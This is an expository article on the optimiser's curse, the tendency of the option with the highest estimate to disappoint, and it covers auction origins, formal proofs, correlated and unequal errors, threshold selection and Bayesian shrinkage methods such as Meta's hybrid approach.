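# The optimiser's curse: how choosing by predictions biases the predictions acted upon

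## Value estimates, choices and expected disappointment

The optimiser's curse is a bias that arises when someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value: on average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates are right on average over all the options, and it requires no optimism or dishonesty from the people who made them. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so choosing the top option favours overestimated options as well as good ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often call it the winner's curse, after a related effect in auctions.

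An option is any of the alternatives in a decision, such as an investment project or a job candidate. Nobody observes an option's true value, which Smith and Winkler define as the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces this definition. The value estimate is the result of the limited analysis actually carried out. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, the estimate comes from a $50,000 consulting job, while the true value might cost millions to work out. The optimiser is whatever picks the option with the best estimate, such as a person, a committee rule or a computer program.

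A true value in this sense is still an average over things that chance will settle. A drilling project with a true value of $10 million may hit nothing, so one bad outcome proves little about the estimate. Over a long series of decisions the good and bad luck cancels, and the average gap that remains between outcomes and estimates is a gap between true values and estimates. Two quantities then describe how well a way of choosing performs:

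- Expected disappointment is the average of the chosen option's estimate minus its true value.
- Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one.

Disappointment is the difference between what the chooser expected and what they got, while regret is the difference between what they could have had and what they got. Ben-Haim calls the first quantity "regret", which can confuse readers because either quantity can be large while the other is zero.

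### Inflated estimates and bad choices

The standard example, again from Smith and Winkler, has three options, each worth exactly 0. An analyst measures each option with an independent error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the estimates are −0.4, 0.3 and 1.1. The optimiser takes the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. If the measurements were repeated many times, the highest estimate would fall below zero only when all three did, which happens one time in eight. As Ben-Haim shows, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and since the chosen option is always worth 0, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation, so if three equally good projects have estimates with a standard deviation of $1 million, the winner will fall short of its estimate by $850,000 on average.

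Regret in this example is zero because all three options are equally good, but the forecast for the chosen option is badly wrong. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The Optimizer’s Curse*, makes the same point about decision trees, diagrams in which chance selects one of many situations and an analyst then picks whichever of two options has the higher estimate. The picks may be the best possible with the available information, but an analyst who values the whole tree by averaging the estimates for the chosen options will value it too highly. The overestimate matters to a firm that borrows against the forecast, even if the firm picked the right project.

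A choice can also produce regret without disappointment. An analyst might value one project at 8 when it is worth 20, and another at 10 when it is worth 10. The optimiser chooses the second project and receives the 10 it expected, so disappointment is zero. Regret is 10, but no one could detect the mistake from the accounts.

In less artificial cases disappointment and regret both occur, but as the options' true values move apart, disappointment keeps falling while regret rises from zero and then falls. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and the same measurement error as before. (An error in the original simulation had put the disappointment at Δ = 1 at 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Ben-Haim's notes still carry the old figures.) At Δ = 0.2 the expected disappointment is 0.84 and the optimiser finds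 the best option only 42% of the time, but each miss loses just 0.2 or 0.4, so the average regret is between 0.12 and 0.23. At Δ = 1 disappointment drops to 0.54 and the optimiser is right 73% of the time, but a miss now loses 1 or 2, so the average regret is between 0.27 and 0.54. By Δ = 3 the optimiser finds the best option 98% of the time, and disappointment is down to 0.07.

An inflated estimate does cause a bad choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box has a reliable label and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the roll of two twenty-sided dice has distorted their labels, and one of them reads 60. Whoever takes that box gets 15 coins fewer than expected and 5 fewer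 than the first box holds.

### Two meanings of "right on average"

Estimates that are right on average can still be wrong on average for the option that the optimiser picks, because "right on average" can mean either unbiased or calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if repeated measurements of the same option would average out at that option's true value. They are calibrated if the options that receive a given estimate are worth that much on average.

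The first can hold without the second, as an invented example shows. A firm has 200 possible projects, 100 worth 10 and 100 worth 20. Its analysts misjudge every project by 5, overestimating half the time and underestimating half the time.

| | Estimate 5 | Estimate 15 | Estimate 25 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects worth 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Projects worth 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
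| **Average true value** | 10 | 15 | 20 | |

The estimates in each row are unbiased, since projects worth 10 receive an average estimate of 10 and projects worth 20 receive an average of 20. But the estimates in the leftmost and rightmost columns are miscalibrated. Projects with an estimate of 25 are worth 20, and projects with an estimate of 5 are worth 10. The optimiser always chooses from the right-hand column, so it expects 25 and gets 20. Regret is zero here as well, because no project is worth more than 20. The errors in the left-hand column are just as large, but they do not affect the forecast for the chosen project, because a firm does not adopt the projects that look worst.

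Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, proves a general version of the pattern for bell-shaped and similar distributions. An estimate above the population average overstates the option's expected true value, and an estimate below the average understates it. A positive error is no more likely than a negative one before the measurement, but it is more likely after a high estimate, because positive errors help produce high estimates.

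In a passage that another commenter on Muehlhauser quotes, Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning". When making the decision, the optimiser knows the estimates but not the true values. The optimiser therefore needs a guarantee that holds for a given estimate, since one that holds for a given true value is of little use at that point.

Calibration can also hold without unbiasedness. If the firm in the table relabels its estimates of 5, 15 and 25 as 10, 15 and 20, each estimate equals the average true value of the projects that receive it. The new estimates are biased in the technical sense, because projects worth 20 now receive an average estimate of 17.5, but the firm is no longer disappointed on average. The relabelling keeps the projects in the same order, so the firm makes the same choice. It could relabel correctly only because it knew the make-up of the whole population,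 and the Bayesian method that Smith and Winkler recommend requires the same kind of knowledge.

### From oil leases to the optimiser's curse

The idea came out of the oil industry. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell worked for Atlantic Richfield (Arco). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had once strained its budget for a couple of years by winning everything it bid on in a sale of drilling rights, and it wanted no repeat. In 1971 the three published an explanation of the industry's poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico, which since 1950 had paid "something less than the local credit union" (quoted in Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). Experts disagree widely about how much oil lies under a tract. The company with the most inflated estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have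 undervalued. Their estimates can therefore be correct on average across all the tracts they bid on but too high for the ones they win. A 1975 paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, supported this hypothesis with a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, Thaler reports, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It is less clear whether the companies failed to allow for the effect, and Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, is cautious about the field evidence. One study of early offshore sales found that tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average, which fits the engineers' account. The study's preferred explanation, however, was that firms had allowed for the number of rivals they expected and then met more. Kagel also mentions that public warnings about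 overbidding may be meant to get competitors to bid less.

In 1974 Keith Brown described the same pattern inside a single firm, without an auction. If a firm considers many investment projects and funds only a few, the revenues of the funded projects will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased across the full set. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% thought that revenue forecasts for investment proposals were overstated. Of those, 37% believed the overstatement was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience. Both may well occur, and a survey of opinions cannot measure how much each contributes. But selection would produce overstated forecasts among the adopted projects even if the firm's staff were honest and experienced.

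J. R. Harrison and J. G. March extended the argument in 1984 to any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives, and called the gap between outcome and expectation postdecision surprise. Thaler applies it to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

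*The Optimizer’s Curse* cites all three of these earlier works. In 2006 Smith and Winkler added the name, a treatment of the effect as a general problem for decision analysis, and a proposed remedy. They also complained that their own profession did not understand the effect well. Erwann Rogard, Hao Lu and Andrew Gelman independently reached much the same result and published it a year later as "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". Their paper has been cited three times in nearly twenty years, and Gelman suspects that its title is the reason.

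### The lone chooser and the bidder

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives both the winner's curse in auctions and the optimiser's curse from taking the highest of a set of noisy judgments, and distinguishes them by what is in the set. In an auction, several evaluators judge one item. In the optimiser's curse, one evaluator judges many items, as when an engineer scores several machine-learning models and keeps the best.

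This changes how informative the losing estimates are. Drilling rights are close to what economists call a common-value good, because the oil is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much there is. Each rival's estimate is therefore another measurement of what the winner bought. The winner never sees those estimates, but can infer from winning that they were probably lower. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, argue that bidders overpay because they don't make this inference, and that a careful bidder would consider beforehand what winning would imply and lower the bid accordingly. A bidder who knows exactly what the item is worth to them doesn't need the inference and isn't exposed to the winner's curse. When a firm ranks its own projects, the losing estimates measure other projects, so they are informative about the winner only to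 the extent that the projects are similar.

In an auction, the inflated estimate also affects the price. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the item is worth. In the milder one, which corresponds to expected disappointment, the item is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still profit. The harsher version requires a price that rises with the bidder's optimism, which a lone chooser does not normally face. Bazerman and Samuelson produced the harsher version in the classroom by auctioning jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, to business students. Although the students' estimates averaged only $5.13, the average winning bid was $10.01.

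A bidder must also allow for the number of rivals. Having more rivals is a reason to bid higher, because it takes more to win, but also a reason to bid lower, because winning is stronger evidence of having overestimated. In experiments that Kagel ran with Dan Levin, moderately experienced bidders in groups of three or four made an average profit of $4.32 per auction, where fully rational play would have earned $7.48. In groups of six or seven, rational play would still have earned $4.82, but the subjects bid more aggressively and lost an average of $0.54. Overbidding by rivals also hurts a well-informed bidder. Arbuzov calculates that if ten bidders all bid their estimates and one of them knows the exact value, that bidder wins only when the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in five hundred auctions.

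## How choosing the highest estimate creates the bias

In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, the expected disappointment is 0.85, but that figure depends on their assumptions about the errors. More generally, Ben-Haim proves that if the estimates are unbiased, the expected disappointment is never negative, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

### The proof

Imagine that an analyst estimates the same options many times, with fresh errors in each round. The best option is the same in every round. The chosen option can change, because it is whichever option has the highest estimate in that round. Three facts give the result:

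1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the optimiser picks the highest one.
2. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
3. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's, because no option is worth more than the best one.

So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

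Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, split the disappointment into two parts:

disappointment = (winning estimate − true value of the best option) + regret

If the winning estimate is 12, the chosen option is worth 7 and the best option is worth 9, the disappointment is 5. The estimate exceeds the best option's value by 3, and the remaining 2 is regret, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best. Neither part can be negative on average, so the winning estimate is on average too high even as an estimate of the best option's value.

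*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, explains that the expected disappointment is strictly positive if there is some chance of a wrong choice. This condition works when one option is better than all the others, but it misses cases where several tie for best. No choice among three worthless options can be wrong, yet the expected disappointment is 0.85. A condition that also covers ties is that another option's estimate has some chance of exceeding the best option's. (If several options tie, the proof can treat any one of them as the best, as long as it is the same one in every round.) With independent normal errors there is always such a chance, though it can be tiny.

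The proof requires only the best option's estimate to be unbiased, so the expected disappointment cannot be negative even if an analyst underestimates all the inferior options. The proof also holds when the errors are correlated or some estimates are noisier than others, though these features affect the size of the disappointment.

### The number of options and the size of the errors

The size is easiest to calculate when all n options have the same true value and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The disappointment is then simply the highest of the n errors, and its average is

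expected disappointment = σ × k(n)

where k(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest draw falls below some value z only if all n draws do, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z. From this Arbuzov obtains

k(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For two options the integral comes to 1/√π, or 0.56. Exact solutions soon run out: *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025), a paper on industrial quality control, gives them for samples of up to five and uses approximations beyond that. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* instead tabulates the values by numerical integration:

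| Number of options, n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k(n) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will fall short of its estimate by $1.54 million on average, and the best-looking of a hundred by $2.51 million. Going from two options to ten adds about as much to the shortfall as going from ten to a hundred. For very long lists, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which approximates the average shortfall in standard deviations for n options, up to 100 million. For a million options it gives 4.87, not quite twice the figure for a hundred. A better-known rule, √(2 ln n), is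 an upper bound that is far too high for short lists, giving 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four options.

Expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options but in direct proportion to the noise, so measuring each option more carefully often reduces it more than shortening the list. Averaging four independent estimates of each option halves the standard deviation of the errors. With ten options, that lowers the expected disappointment from 1.54 to 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 for three options measured once.

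### Options with different true values

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because the errors alone then decide which one has the highest estimate. The table compares Smith and Winkler's corrected results with the figures they printed in 2006, for three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ and errors that still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Spacing Δ | Best option chosen | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 | Difference |
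|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler do not describe the error in their simulation. The old figures match the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option, so the simulation apparently subtracted the best option's value instead of the chosen option's. At a spacing of 1.0, the highest estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value but 0.54 above the chosen option's average value.

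If this explanation is right, the last column of the table is the average regret, apart from rounding. Regret is highest when the spacing is a little smaller than the standard deviation of the errors. As the spacing grows, disappointment shrinks more slowly than one might expect from the success rate. At a spacing of 2.0, the optimiser picks the best option 92% of the time but still expects 0.21 too much on average, because only a large error can push an inferior option into first place.

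A decision-maker seldom knows the spacing of the true values, but may know roughly how much options of a certain kind differ. Suppose that true values vary around an average according to a normal distribution, and that independent normal errors add further variation to the estimates. Let s be the standard deviation of the estimates, and let h be the share of their variance that is real, meaning that it comes from differences in true value. The expected overstatement follows in three steps:

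- The highest of n estimates lies s × k(n) above the average option, on average.
- An option's true value lies only a share h as far above the average as its estimate does, on average.
- The chosen option is therefore truly better than the average option by h × s × k(n), and the remaining (1 − h) × s × k(n) is overstatement.

Suppose that true values have a standard deviation of 3 and errors have a standard deviation of 4. The variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25, so s is 5 and h is 9/25, or 0.36. With ten options, the winning estimate is on average 7.7 above the mean, of which 2.8 comes from the option's true value and 4.9 from error. If all the options were equally good, h would be zero and the average error would be σ × k(n), or 6.2.

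With a hundred options, the highest estimate lies 12.5 above the mean, of which 4.5 is real and 8.0 is error. The longer list produces a better choice and a bigger disappointment, but the ratio of real value to error stays the same. A firm that shortened its list to avoid disappointment would give up real value.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote several new versions, and the researchers picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions. They then checked how much of its measured advantage over the average version remained on other questions. When they selected using 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the advantage remained, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction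 of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. It overstated the share where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because such outliers increase the variance in true values without making it easier to tell the better rewrites apart.

### Correlated errors

The formulas so far assume that the error in one option's estimate is unrelated to the errors in the others. In practice, estimates often share inputs. In Smith and Winkler's examples, alternative plans for developing an oil field all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there, and alternative strategies for a research project all depend on one estimate of the chance of technical success.

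They illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each of which the analyst overestimates or underestimates by a fixed amount with equal probability. Let the amount be $1 million:

- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The chosen option is then overestimated by $1 million, and otherwise underestimated by $1 million, so the expected disappointment is $500,000.
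- If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the expected disappointment is zero.
- If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time. The optimiser always picks that one, and the expected disappointment is the full $1 million.

Only the part of the error that differs between options can affect which one is chosen, so correlation between the errors reduces the expected disappointment. For equally good options with normal errors, a positive correlation of ρ multiplies the disappointment expected with independent errors by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

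The shared part of the error doesn't change the ranking, but it stays in the reported value. If geologists overestimate the oil in a field and this adds $50 million to the value of every plan, the firm still picks the same plan but expects $50 million too much from it. Over many fields, such errors cancel out if they are negative as often as positive, but a constant bias remains. Hu and Tang's experiments introduce a shared error of this kind by measuring every rewrite against the current instruction. If that instruction scored badly by chance, all the rewrites seem to offer a larger improvement than they do.

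Correlation has a different effect when it is between several measurements of the same option. Arbuzov calculates the overstatement for a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models, where each judge's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and preferences for particular models with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one judge, the top score is too high by 2.09 on average. Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce this to 0.66. If their preferences have a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement is still 1.07, and no number of additional judges can bring it below 0.89. Averaging does not remove the error the judges share, and this error affects the ranking because it differs from model to model. A bias that raised every model's score equally would not change which model comes first. Extra reviewers with the same training may favour the same options, which would limit how much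 they reduce the overstatement.

### Unequal noise

When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones are chosen too often. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, whose errors have standard deviations ranging from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the time and the most precise one 0.85%, whereas each would win 10% of the time if they were equally precise. The winner's average overestimate rises from 0.30 when the most precise bidder wins to 1.41 when the noisiest does. The arithmetic is the same for one analyst who estimates ten equally good options with different precision.

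School rankings show the same pattern. Arbuzov cites the statistician Howard Wainer's analysis of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania. Six of them were among the smallest 3% of schools in the state, four times as many as expected from their share. A small school's average rests on few pupils, so a handful of unusually good or bad results can change it a lot. Small units therefore tend to be overrepresented at both the top and bottom of rankings. Someone who looked only at the top might conclude that small schools teach better.

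If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though that estimate tends to be too high. If some estimates are noisier than others, another option may be better. Shrinkage pulls estimates towards a typical value, and pulls the noisier ones further, so an option with a lower but more reliable estimate can then rank first.

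### Acceptance by threshold

An optimiser in the strict sense compares options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Many decisions use a threshold instead, as when a firm funds every project with a positive estimated profit or a journal favours statistically significant results. Such a rule can produce the same bias even when there is only one option, because a positive error makes acceptance more likely.

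Hu and Tang work out the case of a harmful proposal whose true effect is −e, where the measurement error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation e. Across all such proposals, the average error is zero. But suppose someone accepts only the proposals whose measured effect is positive. For these, the error must exceed e, which happens 16% of the time, and such errors average about 1.53e. The accepted proposals therefore appear to bring an average improvement of 0.53e, although each does damage of e.

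The same calculation for other true effects shows that the bias is largest for the worst proposals:

| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average error if accepted | Average measured effect if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2e | 2% | 2.37e | 0.37e |
| −e | 16% | 1.53e | 0.53e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| +e | 84% | 0.29e | 1.29e |
| +2e | 98% | 0.06e | 2.06e |

Passing the threshold is weak evidence about the error in a good proposal's estimate, because a good proposal passes with almost any error, while a bad one needs a large positive error to pass. How much a threshold inflates the accepted estimates therefore depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often improved it, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

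van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a general result for research findings. They assume an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of some effect, such as a drug's, and consider only estimates whose size exceeds a threshold. The average overstatement of the effect's size is always positive. It increases with the noise and with the height of the threshold, and it decreases as the true effect grows. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, a standard error being the standard deviation of the estimate. By their formula, if the true effect is one standard error, the estimates that pass are about 2.5 times too large on average. If the true effect is three standard errors, they are only about 9% too large.

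A stricter threshold therefore keeps out more false findings but exaggerates the weak effects that pass it. Exaggeration is a particular danger in pilot studies, which are usually small and noisy. Researchers often use a promising pilot result to decide how many patients a larger trial needs, and if the result exaggerates the effect, the larger trial will be too small to detect it. The stated margin of error offers little protection, because Van Zwet and Cator show that when a study has no more than a 50% chance of reaching significance, the 95% confidence intervals of the significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

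Unequal noise also matters when candidates are selected by a threshold. Arbuzov shows that if two groups are equally good on average and the threshold is above that average, a larger share of the noisily measured group will pass, and those who pass will be worse on average. Suppose true quality in both groups has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 1.5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. About 9% of the precisely measured group pass, with an average true quality of 1.6. About 14% of the noisily measured group pass, with an average of 1.1.

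Many procedures combine both kinds of selection, taking the best of several candidates and adopting it only if it appears to beat the current choice. Hu and Tang compared 72 such adoptions with a prediction that allowed for both. They included only cases where the researchers had not already used the test questions for an earlier decision. With 16 questions, the measured improvement exceeded the real one by 9.1 percentage points on average, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the excess was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 questions it was 0.1 against 1.3. The prediction was less accurate in some individual settings. On one task with 16 questions, the excess was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that figure comes from only a handful of adoptions.

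## Adjusting estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser quotes, is to adjust all the estimates before choosing among them. The analyst first describes how much the true values of such options vary and how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. The description of the true values is called a prior, because it expresses what the analyst would believe about an option before seeing its estimate. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate what each option is worth on average, given the estimates. The optimiser picks the option with the highest adjusted estimate.

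### The normal case

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution, whose mean and variance are the prior mean and prior variance, and that each estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error. Once the estimate is known, a possible true value is plausible if it is close to both the prior mean and the estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves together. The product is another bell curve, and its peak is where the pull of the prior balances the pull of the estimate:

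(true value − prior mean) / prior variance = (estimate − true value) / error variance

Solving for the true value gives the adjusted estimate:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + h × (estimate − prior mean)

h = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

A bell curve's peak is also its average, so the adjusted estimate is the option's average true value given its estimate. As before, h is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from differences in true value, but each option now has its own h because some estimates are noisier than others. The adjustment barely moves a precise estimate, whose h is near 1, but brings a very noisy one, whose h is near 0, close to the prior mean.

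Adjusting the estimates can change which option ranks first. Let the prior mean be 0 and the prior variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, so its h is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its adjusted estimate is 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, so its h is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and its adjusted estimate is 1.6. Someone who compares the raw estimates takes A and expects 3 but gets 0.6 on average, whereas someone who compares the adjusted estimates takes B and gets the expected 1.6 on average. If the two errors had the same standard deviation, both estimates would shrink in the same proportion and A would stay ahead.

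The result depends on the prior. With a wider prior, high true values are less surprising, and the noisy estimate keeps more of its lead:

| Prior standard deviation | A, adjusted | B, adjusted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | B |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.88 | B |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.95 | A |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.00 | A |

The choice switches at a prior standard deviation of about 2.7. It also depends on the prior mean. If the mean is 2 instead of 0 and the prior variance is still 1, A has the higher adjusted estimate, 2.2 against 2.0 for B. The noisy option, A, is much more sensitive to the prior. Over the range in the table, its adjusted estimate nearly quintuples, while B's rises by a quarter.

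### Why the disappointment disappears

The short proof that the adjustment works starts with all the situations in which the analyst would get a particular set of estimates.

1. Each option's adjusted estimate is its average true value over those situations.
2. The optimiser chooses by the estimates alone, so it picks the same option in all of them.
3. The chosen option's average true value over those situations is therefore its adjusted estimate.

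Since this is true of every possible set of estimates, the expected disappointment is zero. This holds even if the distributions aren't bell curves, the errors are correlated or some estimates are noisier than others. It also holds when options are chosen by a threshold, or by any other rule that uses only the estimates. Choosing the highest adjusted estimate selects the option with the highest average true value given the estimates, so no other rule that uses the same estimates can have a lower average regret.

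Choosing the highest adjusted estimate does not bring the bias back, though one commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that it would, because the adjusted figures are still estimates. Adjusted estimates do contain errors, but the adjustment has already corrected for any error that could be predicted from the raw estimates. A high adjusted estimate is therefore not a sign of a positive error, as a high raw estimate is.

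The guarantee is an average over all the options the prior describes, so it can fail for a particular set. In the example of three worthless options, the highest estimate averages 0.85. An analyst whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1 would halve each estimate and still overestimate the winner's value by 0.42 on average. If the prior is right, other decisions offset this error, because in some of them the true values are far apart and the winner is worth more than its adjusted estimate.

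Like the relabelled estimates of the firm's 200 projects, adjusted estimates are calibrated but biased. In a letter about medical research, Senn (2008) compares confusing calibration with unbiasedness to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European. Van Zwet and Cator show that as the threshold for a noteworthy research finding rises, the bias in the size of the raw estimates grows, while the bias in the shrunken ones vanishes.

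These adjustments work only if the prior is right. Take the earlier case of ten options whose true values have a standard deviation of 3 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. On average, the winner's estimate is 7.7 above the mean and its true value is 2.8 above it. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 6 will adjust the 7.7 to 5.3 and still be disappointed. One who thinks the standard deviation is 1.5 will adjust it to 0.9 and be pleasantly surprised. Both pick the same option, because the estimates are equally noisy. But a firm that relied on the 0.9 could turn down a good project.

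### Learning the prior from other options

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate uses a simple prior, which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The site rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site-wide average (3.66 stars). A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. Karnofsky observes that the site doesn't justify the number ten and that it is unclear what a justification would look like. He recalls that when the site lowered the number, the rankings changed dramatically and little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones.

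In the normal case, the right number of extra reviews is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in quality among beers. This follows from the formula for h, because the error variance of a beer's average score is the first variance divided by the number of reviews. Ten is right if the first variance is ten times the second, and a site with millions of reviews can measure both.

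Methods that estimate the prior from a collection of options in this way are called empirical Bayes. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the prior variance plus the error variance, so an analyst who knows the error variance can find the prior variance by subtraction. With few options, the result is uncertain. Hierarchical Bayes accounts for this uncertainty by treating the prior's mean and variance as unknowns with their own priors. According to Gelman, both Smith and Winkler's paper and his own used hierarchical methods.

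Empirical Bayes suits companies that run many online experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to randomly chosen users, compares them with users who don't see it, and tends to launch the change if it does well. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) recommends fitting the prior to at least 200 past results from the same testing programme. Its prior mixes two normal distributions to allow for changes that do practically nothing, whereas many platforms use a single normal distribution centred on zero. The benefits depend on how well the fitted prior matches the true effects of the changes the programme tests.

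A shared prior assumes that all the experiments come from one population. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) argues that this is often false. If a company mostly tests small changes to page layout and occasionally tests a new pricing scheme, a prior learned from all the tests will shrink the pricing results too much.

One response is to drop the bell curve and let the data determine the shape of the prior. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) does this for 61 experiments that stopped at different times. Those with the highest estimates tended to have larger errors, a sign that they had stopped early. The method barely shrank the four highest estimates, but it shrank two others enough to change their ranks because their variances were extremely large. The estimated prior included a separate value for each of the top four experiments, so its high end was based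 largely on the results it was supposed to correct. A sample of 61 contains little other evidence on how common such large effects are.

### Experiment-specific shrinkage at Meta

Researchers at Meta kept the bell curve but let its width vary between experiments. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, introduced the method, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed it in a longer paper with the same title. The prior mean is zero, and past experiments supply a common prior variance. Each experiment then gets its own prior variance:

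own prior variance = (estimate² + common prior variance) / 4

An experiment with a large measured effect therefore gets a wide prior and little shrinkage. If the common prior variance and the error variance are both 1, the formula gives these results:

| Raw estimate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted with the common prior | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Adjusted with the experiment's own prior | 0.33 | 1.11 | 3.24 | 9.62 |

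The reasoning behind the hybrid method is that a result ten standard errors from zero is hardly ever luck, so halving it must be a mistake. But the method uses each estimate twice, once to set the width of the prior and once as evidence, so a lucky result widens its own prior. The proof that the disappointment is zero therefore doesn't apply to this method. In simulations where the common prior was exactly right, it gave unbiased estimates for the selected experiments. In the same simulations, the hybrid method became less accurate as the noise grew, but much more slowly than the raw estimates did.

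The hybrid method did better when the researchers made the common prior wrong. They did this in three ways:

- The true effects averaged more than zero, while the prior mean stayed at zero. The further apart the two were, the worse the common prior did, and the hybrid method overtook it.
- The true effects had heavy tails, meaning that a few were far larger than a bell curve would allow. In the extreme case, adjusting with the common prior was worse than not adjusting at all.
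- The experiments had to succeed on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. The hybrid method had less bias than the common prior but a larger mean squared error.

The case with two measures violates a condition of the proof, because the choice depended on the click result and the adjustment left that out. If changes that increase clicks also tend to increase revenue, passing the test on clicks is further evidence that a change increases revenue. An analyst who ignores this evidence shrinks the revenue estimate too much.

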